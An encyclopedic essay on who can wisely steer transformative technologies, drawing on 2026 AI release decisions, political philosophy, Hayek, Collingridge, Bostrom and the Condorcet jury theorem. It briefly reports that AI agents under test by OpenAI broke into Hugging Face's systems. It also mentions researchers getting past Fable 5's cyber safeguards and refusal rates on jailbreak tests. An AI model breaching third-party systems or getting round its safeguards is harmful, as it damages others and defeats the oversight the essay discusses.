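# Whether expert judgement or committees can guide the development of transformative technologies

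## What it means to guide a technology, and who might do it

A transformative technology is one that could change human life as much as the industrial revolution did, or cause harm on a comparable scale. Nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence are the usual examples. Guiding such a technology means deciding whether people develop it at all, how fast, in what order and under what safeguards. Governments, scientists and companies have all tried to do this, mostly by handing the question to an adviser, a panel of eminent scientists or a board whose judgement they trusted. Judgement here means the ability to weigh uncertain facts and competing values and reach a sound decision. People have long disputed whether anyone's judgement is good enough to guide a transformative technology, and whether committees make these decisions better or worse than individuals do.

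### One decision, three tasks

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide who could use its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, and without a person guiding it, the model had found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the makers of the software did not know about. That skill could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), nothing in the company's written safety policy required this, so somebody had to use judgement. That judgement had three parts that are easy to confuse.

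One part was predicting consequences. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low for the dangers its policy tracks, such as help with biological weapons, but wrote that this conclusion rested on "judgment calls". The model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so staff had to rely on noisy trend lines and the impressions of colleagues who had used it. The company also admitted that, late in the evaluation, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. Prediction did not get easier over the year. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, relaying reporting by Axios, said that by November employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether anyone could safely release the companies' most advanced internal models.

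Competent people can also make different predictions from the same finding. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cyber abilities behind heavy safeguards, to the general public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards, and the US government, fearing that hostile actors could do the same, restricted the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new abilities. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in reaching that result.

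Better forecasts do not settle how to weigh competing values. Fable 5 runs behind automatic filters that block requests which look like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. After the government stepped in, the company added a filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Engineers can measure both error rates, but deciding how much legitimate work to disrupt in order to stop one attacker is a value judgement. OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it placed in its Critical category of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, against 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI judged that, with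 other safeguards behind those refusals, the remaining risk was low enough for release, though someone who accepted all its figures could have set a different threshold.

Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made this point in 1976, when scientists at Harvard and MIT wanted to splice genes in laboratories in his city. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him telling a public hearing, "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." His claim was about whose losses count, so it would have held even if the biologists had been right about every fact.

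Somebody then has to make the decision last. A company that withholds a model does not stop its competitors from releasing similar ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that American AI companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The April decision therefore gained time and little else. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, says the aim was for defenders to get ahead before less careful actors had the same capability. A decision to publish a model's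 weights, however, cannot be reversed. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in July 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported.

A decision can also be followed only in part and backfire. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused, so he asked journals to accept papers but withhold them from publication, and a few did. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues in the Soviet Union noticed that fission papers were disappearing from an American journal. They took the silence as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder.

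### One person, a small elite or a committee

There are three obvious candidates for the role. The first is a single person, such as a president, a chief executive or a trusted scientist. The second is a small elite of people in leading positions who settle matters among themselves with little formal procedure, as the heads of the largest AI companies could. The third is a deliberative committee, with a fixed membership that meets, exchanges reasons and arrives at a joint recommendation or ruling. National commissions, company boards and panels of citizens chosen by lot are examples. Actual arrangements usually mix these types. Under the process that Anthropic describes, specialists write up their findings about a model, colleagues comment, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision about what the findings mean for the company's risk assessment.

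People who talk of leaving such questions to "the experts" are often unclear about who the experts are. An expert knows a field, and other people in the field can vouch for that knowledge. A member of an elite holds a position, through office, wealth or reputation, which the public or some appointing power recognises. Many people are both, which makes the two easy to confuse. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy did know explosives, and he had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. But he did not know the new nuclear physics, and Nielsen says in his defence that the bomb looks impossible without it. A listener could not have learned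 of that gap from Leahy's rank.

Experts' fields can strongly influence what they recommend. Nielsen suspects that many economists find talk of technological catastrophe unconvincing because their training gives them little feeling for the physical world's hidden potential, and that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics and scarcity. If he is even roughly right, a committee of economists and a committee of physicists could read the same file on a new technology and, in good faith, make different recommendations.

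### Advice and orders

Advisory authority is the right to recommend a decision that someone else makes, while binding authority is the right to order or forbid an action. The Fable 5 affair involved both. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the Trump administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

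The order may still have been unwise. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government had ample power but misread the danger. Szilard, by contrast, saw the danger early but could only plead. A body set up to steer a technology can fail through bad judgement or lack of power, and the remedies are different. A body with poor judgement needs different members or a different way of working, while a weak one needs a statute, a vote or control of a budget. Giving those to a body with poor judgement makes things worse. A bad outcome is therefore not enough to show that a committee judged badly. President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb in 1950 after his government's scientific advisers had recommended against a crash programme, so what followed is weak evidence about the quality of their advice.

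Someone with binding authority can still only advise on matters outside it. OpenAI's leaders had the power to shelve only their own models, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Amodei faced the same limit in November 2026. He delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new advanced models. But he had to call for regulation, as WPXI reported, to stop any company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability without matching progress in safety.

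### The scarcity objection and the dilution objection

In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which Nielsen quotes at length, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate in advance, and that most first guesses about the changes ahead were wrong. He thought only relative safety was possible, and that it depended on "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgement", a long run of small correct decisions. He was fairly hopeful that people would manage this. Someone less hopeful can accept his account of the problem and still ask who will exercise that judgement.

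The scarcity objection is that no available person or small group is wise enough to steer such a technology. The strongest argument for it is that the work requires technical knowledge of several fields, an understanding of indirect effects, fairness towards people with different interests, and steady judgement under commercial or military pressure. Each of these is uncommon, and the combination is far rarer. People cannot acquire it through practice, because the major decisions come only once and their consequences appear years later, mixed with the effects of other events. Those in a position to steer got there by raising money, winning elections or doing brilliant science, and they often have a stake in the result. In an interview with Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said he believes that many AI executives hold their views on safety sincerely, but that commercial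 considerations also matter a great deal. Even if a sufficiently wise person exists, others would need considerable wisdom to recognise her.

According to the dilution objection, wise people can be found, but putting them on a committee dilutes their wisdom through conformity, compromise or poor sharing of information. A member who sees the majority leaning one way keeps her doubts to herself. Discussion centres on facts that everybody already knows, because several people can raise and confirm them, while a fact that only one member knows may never come up. If five members each know a different reason not to release a model, and none of the reasons looks serious alone, the committee can approve the release even though its members together knew enough to refuse it.

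Compromise can also leave a committee with a plan worse than any its members wanted. Suppose every member has one vote, however wise they are. Half want to withhold a model until the safeguards are ready, and the other half want to release it at once so that defenders everywhere can repair their software. They settle on access for a few thousand firms. That may be wide enough for the model to leak but too narrow to help most defenders, which would make it worse than either original plan.

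Each of the two objections rules out the obvious answer to the other. If wisdom is scarce, the natural response is to find the few people who have it and add colleagues in case the choice was mistaken, but the colleagues then dilute that wisdom. If one person decides alone, there is no protection against having chosen the wrong person.

### Judging a decision that nobody can rerun

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026, a wave of break-ins might have followed, or thousands of companies might have repaired their systems months earlier. Nobody will ever observe which. Likewise, a quiet year after a technology is withheld doesn't show whether the caution worked or was needless. Warnings are especially hard to judge for this reason. Nielsen notes that a strong enough argument that some technology threatens humanity would probably change what people do and so avert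 the threat, after which the person who gave the warning may look like an alarmist.

Companies sometimes try to work out what would have happened if they had acted differently. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran retrospective tests and wrote that it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Such tests are about as close as anyone gets to rerunning events, and OpenAI ran these on its own safeguards.

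Even the outcomes that people observe are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of serious harm from releasing a certain kind of model at 1%, and another puts it at 10%. The release goes ahead and nothing bad happens. The cautious adviser looks foolish, but she gave this outcome a 90% chance and her colleague gave it 99%, so it favours him by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After ten such releases without harm, if the risks are equal and independent, the factor is 0.99¹⁰/0.90¹⁰, or about 2.6. That is still weak evidence, and hardly anybody gets to make a decision of this size ten times. One disaster would favour her by a factor of ten, but her colleague's 1% could still have been correct. Judging a decision by its result, a habit psychologists call outcome bias, can therefore make a good decision look bad or a reckless one look good.

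Success therefore has to mean something that an observer can check. Observers can judge predictions by whether a person's stated probabilities match the outcomes of many smaller questions that do get answers. They can judge decisions about values by whether the people who will bear the consequences had a say, and whether the reasons were ones those people could accept even when they lost. A decision held if those it addressed complied for long enough to matter. Under this much uncertainty, a decision is also better if somebody could have reversed it on discovering a mistake. All of these tests are comparative, because the alternative to a mediocre committee may be one executive under pressure from investors, or a race that no one is steering. Showing that committees make mistakes is not enough to show that an alternative would make fewer.

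### What each kind of evidence can show

No single body of evidence covers all this. Philosophical argument can establish whether knowing more gives a person any right to decide for others, but not how many wise people there are. Mathematicians can specify exactly when a group will outperform its members, given assumptions about how often each is right and how independent their errors are. Checking whether the people on an actual committee satisfy those assumptions requires observation.

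In forecasting tests, the same people answer many questions whose answers become known, which provides a record that major decisions lack. These tests measure prediction but not judgement about values, and most of their questions resolve within months or a few years. Experiments on groups can give the same problem to dozens of groups and isolate how discussion changes the answer, but the participants are often strangers who have only an hour for the task and no stake in the outcome.

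Historical cases involve real technologies and real stakes, but they are few, they have no control group, and whoever writes them up knows how each one ended. The record of AI companies is closest to current decisions, but much of it, like the account of Mythos Preview, is what a company chose to publish about itself. Citizens' panels and opinion surveys can show what people value before and after they study a question. Because most panels could only advise, they are poor evidence on whether anyone would obey a panel that gave orders.

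## Philosophical arguments about rule by those who know

### The pilot and the shipowner

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than everyone else aboard but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take control and feast on the stores. One man aboard has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds, but the sailors call him a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people of a democratic city, the sailors for its politicians, and the stargazer for the philosopher who ought to rule.

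The argument is that governing is a skill, like navigation, which few people have because it takes long study, and that a city, like a ship, does best under someone who has the skill. On this view, the few who have it should therefore be in command.

Plato's comparison of a ruler to a navigator is weakest on the choice of destination. As the philosopher Renford Bambrough pointed out in the 1950s, a navigator knows how to reach Egypt, but the passengers decide whether to go there. Plato would answer that his philosophers, who train until the age of fifty before they rule, know the good and therefore know where the city should go as well as how to get there. But nobody has found a way to check that a person has such knowledge, and citizens without it would have to take the ruler's word. Aristotle doubted that skilled people are always the best judges of even their own work. In the *Politics*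 he says that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and that a guest judges a dinner better than the cook.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, tries to defend a milder form of expert rule without assuming that anyone knows the good. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues for epistocracy, any system that gives more political power to the better informed. He argues that jurors who convict a man without following the evidence wrong him, even if he is guilty. Like jurors, voters impose serious decisions on people who cannot refuse them, and surveys find that many voters lack basic political knowledge. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, and that an epistocracy would be preferable if it worked better in practice. The versions he considers include extra votes for people who pass a test, and a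 council of the well informed that could strike down laws but not make them. Applied to technology, such a council could forbid a project but not order one.

Brennan's argument is better at ruling out incompetent bodies than at identifying a competent one. The surveys use questions with known answers, such as which party controls the legislature, but there are no known answers against which to check judgements about a technology that is still being invented. If nobody is competent to judge the technology, a panel of scientists fails Brennan's test along with the voters. The jury comparison also fails here. A court that cannot find a competent jury can free the defendant, but a society that cannot find a competent panel has no neutral option, because declining to decide lets the developers do as they like.

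### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts more of Plato's case than many democrats do. He grants that political decisions can be better or worse, and that some people know better than others which is which. In an earlier paper he allowed that such knowledge would seem to give those who have it a strong but not conclusive claim to power. But he denies that authority follows from expertise. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

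The argument needs a further premise, which Estlund supplied in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted experts to have more influence and voters less. Estlund holds that nobody may rule others on grounds that some of them could reasonably reject. Reasonable people can doubt that any class of experts is wiser overall, since the experts may have biases that their education does not remove. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he says that the possibility of such doubts is enough, whether or not he shares them, so rule by economists or college graduates lacks a justification everyone can be expected to accept. He applies the same reasoning to moral wisdom. According to the account of the debate in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), Estlund imagined that his "morally wise mother" might make better decisions than the economists, and said that this would settle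 nothing about who should rule.

Caplan found the premise suspicious. He thought "because I know best" was a better answer than "because there are more of us", and in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) he said that Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. The worry is serious because Estlund does not count crazy objections, so much depends on who qualifies as reasonable. If people who reject expert rule qualify and people who reject majority rule do not, democracy wins by definition. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people as much as a panel of economists would, and that some bosses can be legitimate. He defends democracy on the grounds that it does better than chance at finding good decisions and does not require anyone to accept a particular group as their superiors. People who think voters do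 worse than chance will reject this defence.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* also argues that the reply does not block every form of epistocracy. Reasonable people already accept that inspectors may close an unsafe reactor, without thinking that nuclear engineers are wiser than they are about life in general. They might therefore accept a body with a narrow remit and a publicly agreed test of competence, even if they would reject a ruling class. The paper gives a different reason for not handing power to the most expert, which is that the available options can depend on who is choosing. An ordinary legislature choosing imperfectly from good options might still do better than experts choosing perfectly from worse ones. For example, a legislature might be able to impose a pause that companies would obey, while a panel of scientists could only choose among measures that companies would ignore.

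Estlund's position is hardest to hold when the stakes are very high. John Stuart Mill thought that a bystander could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. If a panel knew that a release would kill millions, a reasonable person's doubts about its credentials would be a poor reason to let the release go ahead. But permission to use force is different from a right to obedience. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* defines a state as legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands, and as having authority if its commands create duties. Someone might be justified in stopping a dangerous project without having any general claim on the developer's obedience. However, this only helps when the danger is known, and people disagree about whether it is.

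In *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*, Peter thinks that when expertise exists and there is an authority people can trust to act on it, the case for leaving a decision to experts grows stronger the more harm a mistake would do. When the experts themselves disagree about the right decision, she sees a strong case for democracy. Transformative technologies tend to combine very high stakes with expert disagreement, so her first consideration favours experts and her second favours democracy. The disagreement weakens any one faction's claim to rule, but it does not show that people who know less would decide as well. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 10%, both could still be right to reject a popular belief that the risk is zero.

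### Specialists and their sense of proportion

Estlund's objection would apply even to experts with excellent judgement. Harold Laski, a socialist political theorist at the London School of Economics, doubted that experts had such judgement. Harper's Magazine published his essay *The limitations of the expert* in 1930, and the Fabian Society reissued it in 1931. It is an early and unusually direct discussion of whether specialists can weigh their own subject against everything else.

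Laski thought the fault came from the training itself. Administrative Law Matters' *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise* collects the main passages. According to Laski, the expert gives up "the insight of common sense" in exchange for intense experience of one subject. Immersed in a routine, he becomes inflexible at the edge of his field and discounts experience that does not match his own. Public decisions require someone to relate each specialism to the whole of human knowledge, but an expert who tries to do this is drawn away from his subject and stops being an expert. Public decisions also involve values, and Laski held that an expert's values have no special validity. He wrote that "a cabinet of experts would never devise a great policy", and concluded that experts should be consulted at every stage of policy but that a statesman should make the final decision.

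Laski's view implies that a biologist, an economist and a soldier on the same committee might correct one another's sense of proportion, but could just as easily produce three unconnected recommendations, with nobody able to say how much each should count.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows how hard it is to test Laski's argument about experts. In *Invaluable Servants, Impossible Masters*, published in The New Atlantis, Joseph E. Davis uses Laski to argue that leaders gave up their proper role by treating expert judgement as neutral, and that officials reduced health to a single concern and neglected the side effects of their measures. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, cites the pandemic in favour of expert leadership, arguing that epidemiological knowledge had to override public opinion when governments imposed lockdowns. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections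 a school closure would prevent, but their training did not tell them whether preventing those infections was worth a term of lost schooling. To that extent Laski was right, but it does not follow that the politicians who made the trade-off had a better sense of proportion.

The main gap in Laski's argument is that he does not compare experts with anyone else. He offers observations about how experts behave, some of which Administrative Law Matters calls hyperbolic. His statesman has also spent a career in one line of work, which includes winning elections and keeping a party together. *The Role of the Expert in Government*, an old article from the Milbank Memorial Fund, sensibly points out that a good engineer will not necessarily be an efficient highway commissioner, because public administration requires its own talents. But if balancing considerations is a separate talent, some people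 have more of it than others, and we can look for an expert in it, as Plato thought he had found.

### Knowledge that no single body holds

Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning on the grounds that planners must decide without facts that other people have. This problem would remain even if every expert had perfectly balanced judgement. Planners can learn general scientific rules, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. This knowledge is spread among countless people and changes daily, and much of it is lost when officials turn it into statistics. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions with the people who know the circumstances and give them only the further information they need.

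Prices supply that information in a market. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or switch to substitutes, almost all of them without needing to know about the mine.

Hayek said the answer depends on which kind of knowledge matters more in a given case. He allowed that suitably chosen experts may command the best available scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. The economist Roger Koppl extends the argument to experts. In a passage reprinted by Cafe Hayek (2020), he says that nobody can be "a grand meta-expert", because such a person would have to know everything, and then there would be no division of knowledge. If he is right, Laski's statesman is impossible too. But a coordinator does not need to know everything. A judge who could not design a bridge can still do better than chance at choosing between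 two engineers by looking at their records and making each answer the other's criticisms, though she will sometimes be wrong.

Hayek's claim about prices applies poorly to a single catastrophic risk. The price of tin works as a signal because shortages appear gradually and manufacturers bear the losses from their own mistakes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Even a perfectly rational owner would therefore take into account only one hundredth of the expected damage. An insurer with limited capital would have the same problem. People not yet born may bear much of the loss, but they do not bid in the market. Markets also rely on failures to correct mistakes, and they could correct little after a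 failure that few people survived.

The claim about dispersed knowledge is stronger, but how strong depends on the risk. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Answering him required nuclear physics and difficult calculations that a handful of people could do together, and Hans Bethe soon found that the runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. Knowledge dispersed among the public would not have helped. The danger from a general-purpose AI model, by contrast, depends on what millions of users try and on which hospitals run old software. Researchers at Amazon, rather than the developer, found the way past Fable 5's safeguards.

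Hayek's argument is therefore strong against a body that tries to plan how a technology will be used across an economy, and much weaker against one that enforces a single limit. He seems to have thought something similar about ordinary hazards, since in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on poisonous substances and rules requiring precautions in their use. A body enforcing a limit on a dispersed risk would still need outsiders to report what they find, and they would need a reason to do so.

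### Deciding before the effects are known

Some knowledge is missing because nobody has it yet. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

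Leaded petrol fits the second half of Collingridge's dilemma well. American companies began selling it in 1923, engines and refineries developed around it, and the United States did not completely end its sale for road vehicles until 1996. The first half fits less well. Workers at the plants that made the additive died of poisoning in 1924, and at a conference called by the Surgeon General the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee of experts then reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. The dilemma can become an excuse if people assume that nobody could have known. Knowledge was still incomplete, but a body that gave Henderson's warning more weight could have acted on it.

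Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could correct when they turned out wrong; he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He favoured options whose errors show up quickly and cost little to fix, such as small power stations that take a few years to build over giant ones that take decades. Suppose an irreversible plan is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a reversible plan is worth 90 either way, because people can change course. The reversible plan is better whenever the chance of failure is above 10%, so decision-makers don't need to know whether that chance is 20% or 60%. The approach is attractive if wise people are scarce, since it requires less foresight from whoever is in charge.

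Collingridge's rule also has limits. It takes judgement to tell whether a plan is reversible, because one that looks flexible on paper may create an industry that lobbies against changing it. Officials must also be willing to notice their own mistakes, and their reputations give them a motive not to. Above all, some steps have no reversible version, such as releasing a self-spreading organism or publishing the weights of an AI model. Following the rule would mean avoiding such steps, but if a rival is about to take one anyway, waiting may be just as irreversible as acting, and the decision again depends on forecasts.

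### More power than wisdom

Irreversible mistakes are central to a broader argument that humanity has become powerful without becoming equally wise. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan described this imbalance as the deeper source of many modern dangers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared humanity in *Superintelligence* (2014) to small children playing with a bomb. Toby Ord, also at Oxford, built *The Precipice* (2020) around this idea and put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He defined an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise.

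The general argument is that technology increases the power to cause irreversible harm, that wisdom about using power grows much more slowly, and that a wide enough gap between them will eventually lead to disaster. On this view, humanity should become wiser or restrain its power until it has. Ord favours a period of safety followed by a "long reflection" on what humanity should do with its future.

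The premise about wisdom is the least secure because wisdom has no measurable proxy, while power has some, such as the energy released by the largest bomb. It is difficult to say whether governments today are wiser than those of 1945 or only luckier. Ord's one in six is his own considered estimate and does not come from a formula. Still, the argument depends only on the claim that wisdom doesn't automatically grow as fast as power, which is hard to deny.

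The argument's implications depend on whose wisdom is lacking. Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) attributes much of the problem to how the world is organised. He imagines inventions as balls drawn from an urn, one of which may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If such a technology were cheap and easy to use, one person in a million wanting mass destruction would be enough to cause it, however sensible everyone else was. Well-meaning people can also cause harm if any one of them can act alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Read this way, the argument supports stronger steering of technology. Bostrom considers very effective policing and global governance as ways to stabilise such a world, but acknowledges that these would bring serious dangers.

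But if human beings lack wisdom, so do the people who would do the steering. They would also have more power than anyone else, so by the same argument they would be the greatest danger. For example, Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Because large impacts are so rare, they thought the risk of misuse might exceed the natural risk.

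People on both sides can therefore quote Sagan. Supporters of a strong steering body have to show that the main failure is coordination, which rules and enforcement can repair without unusually wise rulers, while its critics have to explain how dispersed actors with the same human failings will avoid the disaster. A body that can stop dangerous projects but cannot start any would partly address both concerns, because it restrains others without acquiring the technology, though it could still block the wrong projects or favour a friend.

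### Open or closed development

AI researchers have argued over a concrete version of this disagreement. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) discuss closed and open approaches to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. In a closed approach, a select group, perhaps chosen for scientific brilliance and moral uprightness, works in secret. In an open approach, anyone can inspect and use the code, as with the Linux operating system. Goertzel and Pitt were building an open system called OpenCog.

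Goertzel and Pitt prefer openness in developing AGI, but they call this preference intuitive and say they will not argue for it rigorously. Their paper is therefore not a proof that elites cannot be trusted with AGI, though others sometimes take it for one. They report "a strong skepticism about self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members were genuine saints. They also expect openness to draw on the intelligence of many more people, who can find flaws that a closed team would miss.

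They also argue, more specifically, that secrecy does not reliably keep AGI from malevolent people. Someone may subvert the group's leaders, an outside party may seize the project by force, or a member may defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. They think no group's confidence that it is immune to these threats deserves to be taken very seriously. This argument concerns security and loyalty, so it holds however wise the members are at the start. It is stronger than their general scepticism about elites, which gives no reason to think that the open alternative is safer.

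In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt admitted that openness has its own danger, since terrorists could use an open project to build something destructive. They took some comfort from how little use terrorist groups had made of the dangerous knowledge already in public. They thought this was because few people in such groups could turn published research into working systems. That explanation is less reassuring now, because a freely available model with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview would supply much of the missing skill. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that neither open nor closed development was a panacea.

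Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives more attention to competition. It separates the control problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people empowered by AI to use it for the common good. Sharing code and scientific results narrows the gap between competitors. If making a system safe takes six more months after the rest is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and remain ahead, while one with a month's lead may be overtaken by somebody less careful. A safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower raises the same problem. If open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, as Mozilla estimates, even closed developers might not have the six months in Bostrom's example.

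Bostrom partly agrees with Goertzel and Pitt about the political problem. He accepts that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he sees an exception when computing power is plentiful and the last obstacle is a single clever idea, because openness then gives a tiny group all the other ideas it needs. Suppose a team's odds of winning rise with the square of its size in a closed world, but in proportion to its size in an open one. A team of 1,000 would then be 10,000 times as likely to win as a team of 10 in the closed world, but only 100 times as likely in the open one. Openness can thus weaken a large elite and improve the chances of a small one that nobody chose.

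Bostrom also considers whether outsiders could correct a group's poor judgement. He suggests that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety, so outside critics should help safety work most. He notes that the argument might reverse for an exceptionally altruistic and careful group, because less conscientious participants could dilute its focus. This version of the dilution objection depends on the group really being exceptional, and any group tempted by the argument will probably think that it is.

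For these reasons he treats openness as several separate choices. He favours sharing safety techniques, and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, because outsiders can then check its plans without receiving the technology. He is much more doubtful about sharing source code and scientific results when advanced AI is close. A project could begin open and close later, which would preserve its options, as Collingridge advised. But Bostrom points out that a developer that can withdraw its openness at any time has made no credible promise to share the benefits. The public would have to trust the developer to share them even after it gained the power to keep them for itself.

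## The mathematics of group judgement

Whoever has the right to decide must still choose whom to consult and how many people to ask. According to the dilution objection, a wise adviser does worse once colleagues join her. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved that under certain conditions a group does better than any of its members. Later mathematicians worked out what happens when those conditions fail.

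### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. Each member independently has the same probability p of choosing it. Condorcet showed that if p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows (keeping the number odd to avoid ties). If p is below one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right.

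In a group of 11, the majority is right when at least six members are. If each member is right with probability p, the probability that exactly k members are right is C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from 11. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives the probability that the majority is right. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 such people it would be right about 98% of the time. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Von Neumann thought that most first guesses about technological change were wrong. If so, a majority vote on first guesses could easily do worse than a coin toss too.

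The theorem weakens the scarcity objection, because members need only be somewhat better than chance. But it assumes that they are equally good, and adding weaker members can dilute a group's judgement. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and two colleagues, each right 60% of the time, join her with equal votes. Their majority is right only 74% of the time. She would need 12 such colleagues for the committee to do better than she does alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable.

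Unequal votes would solve this problem if somebody knew how good each member was. The best weights are proportional to the logarithm of each member's odds of being right, so her vote should count about 3.4 times as much as a colleague's, and four colleagues would have to vote together to overrule her. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows a related result for very large groups, where an arbitrary selection of voters will almost surely fail to reach Condorcet's conclusion, but weights correlated with competence, even imperfectly, can restore it. The competent must still be identified in a way that others can accept, which is the difficulty Estlund raised about epistocracy.

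### Shared errors

Condorcet's theorem also requires each member's mistakes to be independent of the others'. A secret ballot does not ensure this, because people who never confer will still make the same mistake if they have read the same misleading report. Shared concepts and methods have the same effect.

Suppose that on three questions out of four the evidence points the right way and each member is right 70% of the time, while on the fourth it misleads them and each is right only 30% of the time. Each member is then right 60% of the time overall. A committee of 11 would be right about 75% of the time if their votes were independent, but here it is right only about 71% of the time. Adding members cannot raise this above 75%, because the majority in a large committee will almost certainly be wrong on every misleading question. Discussion can help or hurt, because sharing what they know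 makes members better informed but also makes their votes depend on the same sources.

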